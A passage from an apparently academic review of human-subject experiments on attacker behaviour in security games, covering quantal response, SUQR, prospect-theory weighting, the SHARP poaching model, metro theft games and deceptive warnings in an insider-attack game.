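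The shape of the curve depended on the model it was added to. When Abbasi and colleagues added it to SUQR, the best fit was S-shaped, and a 10% chance of meeting an officer counted as about 9%. When they added it to a model that uses expected reward, the best fit bent like the usual inverse S, and the same 10% counted as about 33%. Because the same players' choices produced such different curves, it is hard to accept either one as a measurement of how people see probabilities.

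### A plan without a forecast, and a better forecast

Pita, John and colleagues compared MATCH, which needs no model of the attacker's errors, with the quantal plan in 104 payoff structures, using 363 players and 8,823 games. Players earned or lost 15 cents per point on a small random sample of their games and, unlike those in the earlier study, learned the result of each attack immediately. The researchers also included two games with an obviously best gate and removed anyone who missed it.

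MATCH did significantly better than the quantal plan in 44 of the 104 structures and significantly worse in 6. The other 54 showed no significant difference, which is common when only 25 to 42 people play each game.

In 83 of the 100 new structures, a statistical test rejected the shares of players' choices that quantal response had predicted. MATCH beat the quantal plan in 40 of those 83 and lost to it in 3. In the 17 structures where the test did not reject the forecast, MATCH won 2, lost 3 and drew 12. The quantal plan therefore seldom lost when its forecast was acceptable, but it also seldom did better than MATCH, which uses no forecast.

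Refitting λ did not help quantal response beat MATCH. Pita, John and colleagues re-estimated λ for 15 structures and replayed them with 41 new players. MATCH won 8 and drew 7, and the test rejected the quantal forecast in all 15. Quantal response had already lost in these structures, so the results are weak evidence of its average performance, but they do show that adjusting one noise parameter can't correct a bad score.

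Nguyen and colleagues tested the forecasts of SUQR, which uses a different score, on the 100 structures from the MATCH study. Its predicted shares passed the statistical test in 51% of them, compared with 8% for quantal response. SUQR had an advantage because its weights came from players of the same kind, while the λ of 0.76 for quantal response came from the students. This advantage is unlikely to explain such a wide gap, because Pita, John and colleagues gained little from refitting λ.

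Nguyen and colleagues then compared plans in a series of experiments with 547 people and 11,102 games in total. The main comparison used 22 payoff structures, which they again selected so that the rival plans differed. The plan based on SUQR beat MATCH in 13 structures, lost in 1 and drew in 8.

A version of MATCH that measured the attacker's departures by SUQR's score beat the original in 11 structures and lost in 3. The strongest version also used a tuned β. The SUQR plan beat it in only 5 structures, lost in 3 and drew in 14. The table gives the main comparisons, counting a win or loss only where the difference is significant at the 5% level.

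| Contest | Payoff structures | Wins | Draws | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantal response (λ = 0.55) against prospect theory | 7 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Quantal response against prospect theory with a margin for error | 7 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| Quantal response against COBRA | 7 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| MATCH against quantal response | 104 | 44 | 54 | 6 |
| SUQR against MATCH | 22 | 13 | 8 | 1 |
| SUQR against MATCH with SUQR's score and a tuned β | 22 | 5 | 14 | 3 |

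MATCH had raised the question of whether modelling the attacker is worth the trouble. These results show that it is, provided the model scores the targets well. A robust plan that uses the same score to measure the attacker's mistakes gains most of the same benefit. One research group ran nearly all of these comparisons, usually testing its newest method against its previous one, so an independent replication would be valuable.

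### Nine models and the same choices

Cui and John (2014), in *Empirical Comparisons of Descriptive Multi-objective Adversary Models in Stackelberg Security Games*, re-examined the players' choices rather than the defender's plans. They fitted nine models to three experiments with the game, which together had 1,049 players and about 29,000 attacks. All nine models use the same noisy choice rule, so any difference in fit must come from how they score the targets. One of the models adds a risk attitude to quantal response by applying an exponent to the rewards and penalties.

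The table shows how much each change to the score improved on ordinary quantal response, measured by the Akaike information criterion, which favors a close fit and penalizes extra parameters. A larger number means a bigger improvement. The three experiments have different numbers of attacks, so only figures in the same column are comparable.

| Change to the score | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
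|---|---|---|---|
| Add a risk attitude | 24 | 1,505 | 2,269 |
| Add a bonus for the least covered gate | 216 | 10,126 | 5,532 |
| Use SUQR's weighted sum | 366 | 8,660 | 7,889 |
| Use a weighted sum that includes the defender's payoffs | 378 | 17,409 | 10,742 |

Adding a risk attitude was the least useful change in every experiment. The bonus for the least covered gate also adds just one parameter, but it improved the fit two to nine times as much. The possible gain is clearest in the third experiment, where quantal response scored 33,334 (lower is better), much closer to the roughly 35,500 expected from random guessing than to SUQR's 25,445.

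The sign of the estimated risk attitude also depended on the formula as much as on the players. In all three experiments, the players appeared risk-averse when the score was expected utility, but risk-seeking when the exponent was added to SUQR's weighted sum. This is probably because SUQR has a separate weight for coverage, which had already accounted for the players' caution.

When Cui and John fitted the models to each player separately, no single model fit most of them best. Expected utility with a risk attitude gave the best fit for only 20 of the 1,049 players, and ordinary quantal response for 14. Models that include the defender's payoffs did best for 80%. Cui and John had expected some attackers to sacrifice points to hurt the defender, and they conclude that attackers take the defender's payoffs into account.

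Spite is a doubtful explanation, however. In the five-weight version of SUQR that Nguyen and colleagues fitted, the weights on the defender's reward and penalty are both positive, so players leaned slightly towards gates where the defender does better. The defender's payoffs also influence where the planner puts the guards, so these weights can reflect some feature of the coverage that the rest of the formula misses. In one of the games from 2013, two unguarded gates each offered players one certain point and had the same irrelevant penalty, but the defender would lose 5 points at one and 1 point at the other. Of 88 players, 13 chose the gate with the 5-point loss and 15 chose the gate with the 1-point loss.

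### Intelligence experts and a larger game

Crowd workers may be poor substitutes for people who plan attacks. Nguyen and colleagues therefore recruited 27 current and former members of an elite unit of the Israeli Intelligence Corps and gave them the same 22 payoff structures.

The experts played slightly better than the crowd workers. The λ that best fits the experts' choices is 0.91, against 0.77 for the workers. At those values, when one of two gates is worth a point more than the other, 71% of experts and 68% of workers would choose the better gate. The experts earned a higher average in 34 of 44 games, and the difference was significant in 9 of them. The workers did significantly better in one game.

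DOBSS, the plan for a perfectly rational attacker, also failed against the experts. The SUQR plan, which still used weights from crowd workers, beat it in all 22 structures, significantly in 19. SUQR's lead over MATCH shrank to 6 wins, 3 losses and 13 draws, and its average was higher in half of the structures. With only 27 players, the experiment could have missed moderate differences in either direction.

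Refitting the weights to the experts' data gave −11.0 for coverage, 0.54 for reward and 0.35 for penalty. For the experts, ten percentage points of coverage offset about 2.0 points of reward, and a penalty one point harsher offset 0.65 points. The corresponding figures are 2.7 and 0.4 for the crowd workers, and 1.8 and 0.6 for someone who chooses by average payoff. The experts therefore look close to risk-neutral, and show much less of the extra caution seen in the crowd workers. Nguyen and colleagues stress instead that both groups rank the three factors in the same order. They could not bring the experts back to test a plan with the new weights, so nobody knows how much it would have gained.

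The other new setting had 24 gates and 9 guards, and about 45 crowd workers faced each plan. With the weights from the eight-gate game, the SUQR plan beat MATCH in 8 of 22 structures and lost in 3. After the researchers refitted the weights to 388 choices from the larger game, the SUQR plan had 11 wins and 1 loss.

The new weights were −15.29, 0.53 and 0.34. The weights on coverage and reward had both grown by roughly half, as they would if players' preferences stayed the same but their choices became more consistent. The researchers had expected people to find 24 gates tedious. The refit may have succeeded more because it estimated the noise better than because it captured anything new about how players weigh danger against reward. Weights from one site may not suit another of a different size. A few hundred observed attacks are enough to correct them, but few defenders ever see that many.

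### Crowd workers as stand-ins for attackers

The most obvious weakness is the small stakes. In the 2013 games, a player could lose at most 10 cents on a single attack. Zeif and Yechiam's doubts about small stakes apply here, and the low pay could explain why SUQR gives little weight to penalties. Raising the stakes to 15 cents a point did not change the general picture, but that is still a tiny sum.

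Another limit is that players of The Guards and the Treasure had to attack. The game can therefore show how attackers choose among targets, but not how many people a given level of coverage deters, which is often the main thing a police force wants to know. The players also did not have to learn the coverage by watching the guards, whereas most real attackers do.

Haste probably makes the players' choices noisier. In the 2013 study, players had under a minute to compare eight gates, each with its own coverage, reward and penalty, and earned about $4 an hour. A group that plans one attack over several months can check its calculations. The results with the experts suggest that skill and care reduce errors without eliminating them, but those experts were also playing a short game with nothing serious at risk. Screening reduces the noise, since the researchers who tested MATCH and SUQR removed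 the most careless players before measuring anything.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their participants and the way they presented the choice don't match a real security setting. They argue that their models rest on features of human choice that many other studies support, and suggest that a defender start with the fitted parameters and adjust them as real attacks come in. The support is stronger for noise in people's choices than for any particular risk attitude. Students, crowd workers and intelligence experts all failed to choose the best gate reliably, and the defense plan that assumed they would did very badly against each group. The fitted parameters vary with the payoffs, the size of the game and the people.

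Researchers nevertheless use these estimates in new settings. *Beyond Best Response*, the 2026 study of decoys in a military network, takes its values of λ from human experiments in physical security, and lists this as a limitation. A rough value is enough there, because the quantal plan kept its advantage across a wide range of λ. But a defender who wanted to predict which server an intruder will attack would need data from intruders.

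## Online experiments with repeated attacks

Poachers and thieves attack repeatedly and can learn from each attack, and the defender can use one month's attacks to improve the next month's plan. Games with a single attack leave out both kinds of learning, so Kar and colleagues asked the same people to play their poaching game for five rounds, with a new patrol plan in most rounds.

The players looked at a map of a park with 25 cells and chose one in which to set a snare. Nine rangers guarded nine of the cells. The players could see the coverage of each cell, but not where the rangers were. The park held 96 animals, with at most 10 in a cell. A successful snare earned the player one point per animal in the cell, minus up to 2 points for the cell's distance from the starting place, and the defender lost one point per animal. A player who met a ranger in any cell lost 1 point. The researchers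 used four maps: one with the animals crowded in the centre, one with them near the edges and two with them scattered at random.

In the first round every group faced a maximin plan, because there were no earlier attacks to learn from. The researchers then fitted a model to each group's choices, used it to compute a new plan and invited the same people back. Each group faced one type of plan on one map, and one group per map had maximin plans throughout. Between 42 and 49 people started in each group, and about 38 played all five rounds. The 20 experimental settings took an average of 2.3 weeks each, or 46 weeks in all. Players earned 50 cents a round, $2.50 for finishing and a bonus that depended on their attacks, and their total pay was about $7.60 each.

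### Poachers who seem to like rangers

In the fits to the opening round, SUQR's weight on coverage had the wrong sign. It was positive on both maps for which Kar and colleagues report it (2.876 and 1.435), although the players mostly chose cells with moderate to very low coverage.

A fixed patrol is the best plan against an attacker with those weights, but it would leave the same 16 cells open every day. If any of those cells hold four animals, the defender loses 4 points on every attack there, much worse than the maximin result.

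The maximin plan, which puts more rangers where there are more animals, can explain much of the wrong sign. It equalises the defender's average result across the cells that it guards, and this fixes the coverage of each one. Suppose a cell has n animals, a catch earns the defender r points (the same in every cell) and the equalised average is v. Then

coverage × r − (1 − coverage) × n = v

coverage = (n + v) / (n + r)

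Coverage therefore depends only on the number of animals. On the first map, a corner cell with two animals had a coverage of 0.25, so every other cell with two animals must have had the same coverage. No player in that round could choose a cell with many animals and few rangers. Only the small deduction for distance kept coverage and reward from rising and falling exactly together, so the fitting program could easily attribute the animals' attraction to coverage.

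### The curve that repaired the model

Using Gonzalez and Wu's weighting curve corrected the sign, and the fitted curve was S-shaped. Kar and colleagues did not assume this shape, since they tried values from 0 to 4 in steps of 0.1 for both parameters, a range that also allows a straight line and the usual inverse S.

They also changed the other features in a way unrelated to risk, and this nearly halved the error. When the score counted animals and distance separately, instead of using the single reward figure shown on the screen, the squared error on attacks held back from the fitting fell from 0.197 to 0.103 on one map and from 0.207 to 0.114 on another.

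The table compares three fits to first-round attacks on the same map under the same maximin plan. The first two, from Kar (2017), *When AI helps Wildlife Conservation*, apply different fitting methods to the same group of players. The third comes from a different group, whose data went into SHARP, the model described below. The percentages and distance figures are calculated from the fitted parameters.

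| | Group 1, random-subset search | Group 1, spreadsheet solver | Group 2, random-subset search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curvature γ | 2.8 | 2.9 | 1.6 |
| Elevation δ | 2.4 | 3.9 | 1.2 |
| A coverage of 10% counts as | 0.5% | 0.7% | 3.4% |
| A coverage of 25% counts as | 10% | 14% | 17% |
| A coverage of 50% counts as | 70% | 80% | 55% |
| Extra animals that offset one unit of distance | 0.4 | 1.1 | 4.3 |

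All three curves are S-shaped and far from prospect theory's usual curve, on which 10% counts as 18%. The shape looks dependable, but the other estimates do not. Two groups who saw the same map and patrols appear to differ tenfold in how much they disliked distance. About 45 attacks spread over 25 cells are too few to estimate so many parameters reliably.

The data from this game cannot be used to estimate the weight poachers give to the penalty. The penalty was −1 in every cell, so it adds the same amount to every score and cancels out of the choice rule. The reported fits with a weighting curve all give the penalty a weight of −0.3, which would mean that harsher penalties attract poachers, but no choice in the data could have corrected that value. The poaching game therefore tests only prospect theory's weighting curve and gives no information about loss aversion.

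### Where the S shape might come from

The way the model combines the features could by itself produce an S-shaped curve. For a player who goes by average payoff, ten more percentage points of coverage lower the payoff from attacking by 0.3 points at a cell with a reward of 2 and by 1.1 points at a cell with a reward of 10, because more reward is at stake. SUQR adds the features, so it gives coverage the same importance at every cell. Since the maximin plan puts most of its rangers at high-reward cells, the fit can compensate by making high coverage count for disproportionately more, as an S-shaped curve does.

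*Comparing human behavior models in repeated Stackelberg security games* (2016), the extended version of the poaching study, tested whether the S-shaped curve depended on the formula used. When the weighted probabilities multiplied the payoffs, as in prospect theory, the curve was still S-shaped, although this version predicted attacks less well than the weighted sum. A different weighting function, by the economist Drazen Prelec, also came out S-shaped once the researchers allowed it to bend either way. The S shape therefore does not depend on one particular formula, at least in this game.

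Experience may have reinforced the S-shaped curve, but it can't have started it, because the curves in the table come from first-round attacks, when players had finished only two practice games and a short test of whether they understood the rules. People who learn odds by trying tend to act as if rare events were rarer than they are, which is also the effect of an S-shaped curve. A player who has raided several lightly guarded cells without meeting a ranger might stop worrying about a 10% risk. But if experience had produced the S, the curve should have started closer to the usual inverse S and moved away from it as results accumulated. Kar and colleagues found little change in the curvature between rounds one and four.

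Kar suggests that the number of options matters. Most research on probability weighting asks people to choose between two or three gambles, whereas these players had 25 cells to compare. They may have sorted the cells into safe and dangerous ones first and then looked for animals among the safe ones. A model fitted to players who did this would give low coverage almost no weight, with the weight rising steeply at intermediate coverage. The display may have encouraged this sorting by colouring cells from green to red according to coverage. Kar concludes that the evidence does not support the idea that players misread the interface, but players could read the map correctly and still use it as a shortcut. If they did, the curve describes how people cope with many options rather than how they perceive risk, and it might not apply to a burglar choosing between two houses.

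Some players might also have chosen oddly because they disliked the idea of killing animals. Kar ran a second version of the game with soldiers in place of poachers and found similar results.

### Success, failure and SHARP

Players were more likely to repeat a similar attack after a success than after a failure. Kar and colleagues counted how often a player's next attack went to a cell similar to the last one in coverage, animals and distance. On average across four types of plan on two maps, players chose a similar cell after 75% of successful attacks and 52% of failed ones, a statistically significant difference. The gap was sometimes wider. Between rounds two and three in one setting, 80% of successful players chose a similar cell, compared with 33% of unsuccessful ones.

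Learning is the natural explanation, but differences between players could produce part of the gap. A player who clicks at random meets a ranger 36% of the time, since nine of the 25 cells have one, and seldom picks similar cells twice. A player who looks for lightly guarded cells meets fewer rangers and makes similar choices in every round. A group containing both types would repeat their choices more often after success than after failure, even if nobody learned anything. A better test would compare players who attacked the same cell in the same round, because only chance would then determine who succeeded.

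Kar and colleagues built the pattern into a model called SHARP. It starts from SUQR with the weighting curve and then adjusts the score of each kind of cell according to its record. For each round, the cell's vulnerability is

vulnerability = (successes − failures) / (successes + failures)

which runs from −1 to 1. The cell's attractiveness, A, is its average vulnerability over the rounds so far. SHARP then computes

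score = (1 − d × A) × (coverage term + distance term) + (1 + d × A) × (animals term + penalty term)

If attacks on a kind of cell have usually succeeded, its rangers and distance count for less and its animals for more. The number d limits this adjustment while data are scarce. It is 1 divided by the number of rounds still to come, so in a five-round game it rises from 0.25 after the first round to 1 after the fourth.

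Kar and colleagues give the example of a cell with two animals, a coverage of 0.25 and a distance of 4. With one set of fitted weights, coverage contributes −0.41 to the score, distance −2, animals 1.8 and the penalty 0.3, for a total of about −0.3. If every first-round attack on such cells succeeded, A is 1 and the score rises to about 0.8. (These figures differ slightly from the published ones, which do not quite follow from the stated weights.) The cell's chance of being attacked about triples relative to that of a cell whose score has not changed.

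For combinations of features that never appear in a round, SHARP estimates vulnerability from the five most similar combinations that do, giving more weight to closer matches.

The adjustment is crude in two ways. One success in one attack gives the same vulnerability as ten in ten, and with about 40 attacks a round, many cells will have only one or two attacks. SHARP also applies the pooled record to every player, whereas the 75% and 52% describe how people reacted to their own results. Players could see only their own snares, so one player's success gave the others no reason to change. Still, a defender who can't tell which poacher set which snare has little choice but to pool the records, and real poachers may well talk to each other.

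### What the plans earned

The largest losses came in the second round, when the defender first relied on a fitted model. On the map with the animals near the edges, the plan based on SUQR with the weighting curve scored −5.26, while maximin scored −0.18 and SHARP −0.10. In that round, every plan based on a fitted model except SHARP's did significantly worse than maximin.

Kar and colleagues argue that the learners had enough data but that it lacked variety. Each group had seen one plan, with a narrow range of coverages. The formula for maximin coverage makes the problem worse because it links the number of rangers to the number of animals. The second-round plan breaks that link and offers players combinations that nobody in the data had faced, so the defender relies on the model for cases the data don't cover.

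As the plans changed between rounds, players faced more distinct levels of coverage, and the SUQR plan improved. On the map with the animals in the centre, it beat maximin from the third round onwards, but it took all five rounds to make up for the early loss. The other two models were still behind maximin in total after five rounds on both maps. One of them, Bayesian SUQR, had the worst five-round total on both maps. It gives each attack its own set of weights to represent different kinds of poacher, and it was the original basis of PAWS, a system for planning wildlife patrols. In a real park a round may last for months, and better patrols in later rounds cannot replace the animals already lost.

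Part of the early trouble may come from how the researchers fitted the weights. In *Learning Bounded Rationality Models of the Adversary in Repeated Stackelberg Security Games*, Kar, Fang and colleagues compared maximum likelihood, which picks the single best set of weights, with Bayesian updating, which starts with a list of candidate weights and raises the probability of those that predicted the observed attacks. In the second round, one version of Bayesian updating predicted attacks significantly better than maximum likelihood in four of six datasets, and another did so in two. The comparison used recorded attacks, so it does not show how much a defender would have gained.

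SHARP did significantly better than all the other plans in every round and on all four maps, but its margin depended on the plan it was compared with. In the second round on the edge map, it beat the SUQR plan by more than 5 points but maximin by only 0.08, which is tiny when a raid on an unguarded cell can mean a loss of 10 points. In that round, SHARP avoided the losses that the other forecasts led to, but maximin, which uses no forecast, avoided nearly all of them too.

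A further test separated the effects of two parts of SHARP. On the first map, a version with d fixed at 1 beat the SUQR plan but lost to the full model. The adjustment for success and failure therefore helped, and so did limiting it in the early rounds. It is harder to judge how much the weighting curve contributed, because every learning model in this contest used one.

Each planner also learned from its own group of players. The table of fits shows that two groups' responses to the same first-round plan can produce very different weights, so a planner may do well in round two because its group happened to be easy to model. This is unlikely to explain all of SHARP's lead, because SHARP succeeded on four maps, each with a new group.

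The extended study added a model based on reinforcement learning, in which people repeat actions that worked and drop those that did not. It did poorly compared with SHARP. Such models come from games in which both sides move at once and learn only from their own results. Here the poachers could also see the new patrol plan before each attack, and a model based only on past payoffs leaves that information out.

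The researchers then took the game to Bukit Barisan Seletan National Park in Indonesia, where wildlife security experts played the poachers. The extended study reports that SHARP was superior there too, and Kar's thesis presents evidence that the experts also adapted to their earlier results. These players knew far more about poaching than the online workers, but their knowledge came from law enforcement, and they still saw the coverages on a screen, which real poachers cannot.

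### The metro theft game

A poacher in Kar's game commits to one cell per round. Much urban crime is less planned, since a thief who sees an officer can move on. Abbasi and colleagues modelled this kind of thief in the metro game, in which players collected stars from stations that officers patrolled. Players could see the average time officers spent at each station but not their routes, and they found out whether an officer was present only when they arrived. Travel used up their limited time, and after each visit there was a 10% chance that the game would end.

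Abbasi and colleagues fitted the models to 70% of the data and tested them on the rest. The table shows the Akaike information criterion (lower is better), the average error in predicting moves between stations, and the p-value from a test of whether the model at the bottom predicts better. A difference is usually considered significant if the p-value is below 0.05.

| Model | Akaike criterion | Average error | p-value against the last model |
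|---|---|---|---|
| Quantal response | 8,801 | 0.187 | 0.005 |
| Quantal response, power form | 8,748 | 0.180 | 0.10 |
| Power form with a weighting curve | 8,623 | 0.178 | 0.18 |
| SUQR | 8,461 | 0.175 | 0.34 |
| SUQR with separate weights when an officer is in sight | 8,443 | 0.170 | 0.43 |
| The same with a weighting curve | 8,364 | 0.164 | 0.99 |
| The same with gains and losses as well | 8,362 | 0.164 | |

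The paper concludes that adding prospect theory to SUQR improves the forecast, but the p-values against both versions of SUQR without it are far above 0.05. The Akaike criterion favours the weighting curve more clearly, by about 79 points, but it overstates the evidence because it treats every move as independent when the same 167 people made them all. Replacing quantal response with SUQR lowered the criterion by 340 points, more than four times as much as adding the curve to SUQR. Part of that gain comes from a better list of features, since SUQR in this game also includes the distance to each station and its number of connections.

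The evidence for the S-shaped curve is weaker here than in the poaching game. The curve fitted with SUQR shows the underweighting that makes it an S only at coverages below 13%. Above that, players seem to overweight the chance of meeting an officer, treating a 30% chance as 47% and a 50% chance as 77%. The curve also became an ordinary inverse S in the power-form model, which multiplies the weighted probability by the reward. In the poaching game, it stayed an S when the model changed from adding to multiplying.

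The other surprising result is that, in the best model, a loss of 2 stars carries about half the weight of a gain of 2, and a loss of 8 about nine-tenths the weight of a gain of 8. Abbasi and colleagues describe this as the opposite of what prospect theory usually finds. But players in this game could not lose stars. The model counts a move to a station with fewer stars than the current one, for instance from 10 stars to 2, as a loss, when it is really a smaller gain.

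A low weight on such losses means only that players moved to poorer stations more often than a loss-averse model would predict. People who enjoy moving around, or who want to see whether an officer has left another station, would produce the same estimate. Adding gains and losses also improved the Akaike criterion by only 2 points and left the average error almost unchanged. Capture carried no penalty in the game, so the results cannot show how thieves feel about being caught, which is the loss that matters most to them.

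### Learning over many attacks

Because the metro game ended at random, some players made many more moves than others. In *Adversaries Wising Up*, Abbasi, Ben-Asher and colleagues (2016) ran a version that could not end at random before the fiftieth attack. They excluded people who had misunderstood the rules, leaving 191 players. They sorted these players by how often they moved to a different station, and ranked the stations by average reward per unit of time, with 1 for the best.

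| Players | Moved to a different station | Average rank of the station attacked | Fitted λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low mobility | at most 10% of the time | 1.2 | 1.28 |
| Medium mobility | between 10% and 70% | 1.7 | 0.69 |
| High mobility | at least 70% | 3.0 | 0.07 |

Players who stayed put had usually found one of the best stations, while restless players chose almost at random. Fitting quantal response to everyone together gives a λ of 0.41, which describes none of the three groups. Some of the apparent noise in a mixed population therefore comes from differences between people, and a defender who plans for one average attacker will misjudge most of them. Restless players also earned less, partly because the rules made travel use up time that stationary players could spend collecting stars.

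Over five blocks of ten attacks, the share of low-mobility players grew, the share of high-mobility players shrank, and more attacks went to the station with the best average. The fitted λ also rose. This fits the poaching result, since people who repeat what worked and drop what failed tend to end up at rewarding stations with few officers. So a λ estimated from a thief's first few crimes will probably be too low for later ones.

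Abbasi and colleagues compared two ways of predicting this change. The first re-estimated quantal response or SUQR after every ten attacks. The second, instance-based learning, simulated a player who remembers the outcome of each visit, recalls recent and frequent outcomes most easily, and goes to the station with the best remembered average. Over all players, the average errors were nearly the same, at 0.23 for both instance-based learning and the updated SUQR and 0.24 for SUQR without updating. Among the low-mobility players, who had learned most, instance-based learning did much worse, with an error of 0.50 compared with 0.17 for the updated SUQR.

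None of these models includes a risk attitude. As in the first metro game, players who met an officer lost only time, so their only reason to be cautious was to earn more. The experiment can show people getting better at finding the highest average earnings, but not whether a thief who faces prison would come to accept the same risks. It also cannot show whether experience changes how people weigh probabilities, because the screen displayed the officers' average presence throughout. A direct test would have two groups attack the same patrols, one reading the coverage and the other learning it from their own attacks, and then compare the curves fitted to each group.

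Planners have started to account for attackers who learn. *A behavioral approach to repeated Bayesian security games* (Caballero, Cooley and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the attacker follows experience-weighted attraction, a theory from behavioural economics. An option's attraction rises with the payoffs it has brought and, to a smaller extent, with the payoffs it would have brought if the attacker had chosen it. The defender does not know the attacker's exact parameters, so it assigns probabilities to their possible values. The method then breaks the repeated game into a series of bandit problems, in which a player chooses between options and learns their payoffs only by trying them.

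This goes further than SHARP in one respect, because the defender weighs what a plan will reveal about the attacker as well as what it will earn now. This matters because a lack of varied evidence caused the heavy second-round losses in the poaching game. Caballero and colleagues tested their policies on a defence-related case study, against simulated attackers who learn as the theory assumes. People may not learn this way, and the reinforcement-learning model's poor result in the poaching game is a reason to check with human players before relying on the policies.

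## Experiments with deceptive warnings and decoys

The defenders in the poaching and metro games hid their rangers and officers but never lied about how often they were present. Real defenders often bluff. A homeowner may put up a sign for an alarm that doesn't exist, and a company may add fake servers to its network. Whether a bluff works depends on both the attacker's beliefs and their attitude to risk, which are hard to tell apart.

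### A warning that is sometimes false

Cranford, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Cognitive Theory of Cyber Deception*, tested bluffs with the insider attack game. Each participant plays an employee who tries to steal data from one of six computers while two security analysts watch one each. The screen shows each computer's reward, penalty and coverage. After the participant picks a computer, a message may warn that an analyst is watching it. The participant then continues the attack or withdraws for zero points.

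If an analyst is watching, the warning always appears. If nobody is watching, it appears with this probability, where the penalty counts as a positive number:

chance of a false warning = (coverage × penalty) / ((1 − coverage) × reward)

One computer in the first round had a coverage of 0.36 and a reward and penalty of 5 points each, so the chance of a false warning when it was undefended was 0.36/0.64, or 56%. Out of 100 attacks on it, an average of 36 bring a true warning, 36 a false one and 28 no warning. A player who sees a warning is therefore equally likely to win or lose 5 points, so continuing is worth zero on average, the same as withdrawing. Under the theory, ties again go in the defender's favour, so a perfectly rational attacker withdraws.

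The researchers recruited 290 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, who made 100 choices each and earned 2 cents a point.

| Warnings | Players | Predicted attack rate, perfectly rational player | Actual attack rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96 | 100% | 98.4% |
| True and false | 98 | 33% | 79.4% |
| True and false, with the share of false ones shown | 96 | 33% | 81.1% |

Players continued after roughly 72% of warnings, whether the warning was true or false, so they could not tell the two apart. The false warnings still gave the defender some protection. Players attacked about 80% of the unwatched computers they picked, compared with nearly all when there were no warnings. The theory had predicted 50%.

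The players were more rational than the gap between 33% and 79% suggests. Continuing after a warning is worth zero, so a player who ignores every warning earns as much on average as one who obeys them all. With the computer in the example, both earn 1.4 points per attempt. The three groups' total points did not differ. A quantal attacker, who splits choices evenly at a tie, would continue after half of the warnings and attack in about two-thirds of all trials. A defender who had planned for noisy choices would have expected most of the attacks that the rational forecast missed.

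Players continued after 72% of warnings, which would make them look risk-seeking if these choices were ordinary gambles. Noise does not explain why the rate was 72% instead of 50%. Neither does loss aversion, because someone who weighs losses even slightly more than gains should refuse an even bet of 5 points.

### Predicting attacks from memory

Cranford and colleagues explain the extra attacks without any risk attitude. They use instance-based learning, the memory model from the metro game. The simulated player stores each past choice as an "instance" made up of the situation, the action and the outcome. Each instance has an activation, which is higher if it is recent, frequent or similar to the present choice:

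activation = ln(sum of t^(−0.5) over its past occurrences) + similarity to the present situation + noise

Here t is the time since an occurrence. An instance's weight is proportional to e raised to its activation. An option's blended value is the average of its remembered outcomes, using these weights. The simulated player picks the computer with the highest blended value, sees the message, and then works out a new value from memories of attacks with the same kind of message. It continues if the new value is above zero.

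Suppose a player has twice continued after a warning, winning 5 points four trials ago and losing 5 points on the last trial. If we ignore similarity and noise, an outcome from t trials ago has a weight of 1/√t, so the win counts 0.5 and the loss counts 1. The blended value is (0.5 × 5 − 1 × 5)/1.5, or about −1.7, so the player withdraws.

However, the simulated player also stores the outcome it expected before each choice. Before the loss, its only memory was a win, so it expected +5. That expectation is as recent as the loss and has the same weight, which makes the blended value (0.5 × 5 + 1 × 5 − 1 × 5)/2.5, or +1. The player now continues despite the loss. Cranford and colleagues identify this as confirmation bias, the tendency to hold on to an expectation despite contrary evidence. In *Toward Personalized Deceptive Signaling for Cyber Defense Using Cognitive Models* (Cranford, Gonzalez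 and colleagues, 2020), a version of the model without stored expectations attacked on only 49% of trials, compared with about 79% for people and for the full model.

The same rule can also produce cautious players. A player whose first few warnings happen to be true will start to withdraw, and withdrawing doesn't reveal whether a warning was false, so the caution can last all game. A player who attacks despite a few false warnings early on keeps attacking and finds more of them. An observer would call the first player risk-averse and the second risk-seeking, although both follow the same rule with the same settings, choosing the option with the better remembered average. The simulated players' attack rates ranged from about 20% to almost 100%, much like those of the real players.

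Relying on memory can also produce choices that look like probability weighting. A player who has never met an analyst at a lightly watched computer has no bad memory to include in the average, so the rare danger counts for little. The same happens when people learn a gamble's odds by sampling it.

The model's average error in predicting the attack rate on each trial was 0.04, but this fit partly reflects hindsight, because the researchers had revised an earlier version of the model after seeing how people played. The simulated players also started with two invented memories, a gain of 10 points without a warning and a gain of 5 with one, though these faded quickly. For the group that saw the share of false warnings, the model fitted much better without that number, which suggests that the players ignored it.

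Cranford and colleagues also used the model to predict individuals. After every trial, they overwrote the simulated player's latest memory with what the real player had done and earned. The model then predicted the player's next choice correctly 86% to 91% of the time, depending on the round. That is roughly ten percentage points better than always predicting an attack, which would have been right about 79% of the time. The researchers did not compare the model with a prospect-theory or SUQR attacker in this game. In the metro game, instance-based learning was no better overall than SUQR with regular updates.

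### Giving players something to lose

In the standard game, a player whose total fell below zero lost no money, so early losses were partly free. This could explain some of the boldness. Cranford, Gonzalez and colleagues tested this with 396 players in *What Attackers Know and What They Have to Lose*. Half received a base payment of $1, and the others received 100 points, also worth $1, which they could lose in the game. The researchers also hid the coverages from half of the players in each group.

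Overall, the players who could lose their starting points did not attack significantly less often than the others. They were more cautious only in the first two rounds, and only if they could see the coverages. By later rounds, the other players had also built up points to lose.

This early caution is weak evidence of loss aversion. A player who has no points and cannot go into debt has nothing to lose by attacking, so even someone who cares only about average earnings should attack more often in that position than with 100 points at risk. The experiment changed the real payoffs as well as how players might see them.

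Players attacked somewhat less often when the coverages were hidden. The researchers attribute this to which computers the players chose rather than to ambiguity aversion. When they couldn't see the coverages, players preferred computers with high rewards and low penalties. The defender watched those computers more and showed more warnings there, so the players withdrew more often.

### Adapting the warnings to the player

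Each bluff that a player calls makes the next warning less believable, which is a weakness of bluffing at a fixed rate. In *Adaptive Cyber Deception*, Cranford, Aggarwal and colleagues therefore let a program change the rate for each of 99 players. Everyone began with ten trials in which all warnings were true. After every ten trials, the program chose whether the next ten would be truthful again or include the usual bluffs.

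A truthful block has a cost, because the player can attack unwatched computers without seeing a warning. The program estimates this cost as

extra attacks = 1/3 × 10 × (1 − chance that the player continues after a warning)

The benefit of a truthful block is that attacks after warnings bring losses, which should make the player believe later warnings. The program estimates this benefit as one-third of the trials left after the block, multiplied by the expected fall in the player's chance of continuing. For a player who continues after 75% of warnings, the downside is about 0.8 attacks. If a truthful block would lower that rate to 70%, the benefit is about 1.2 attacks with 70 trials left and 0.5 with 30 left, so the program would choose truth early in the game and bluffs later.

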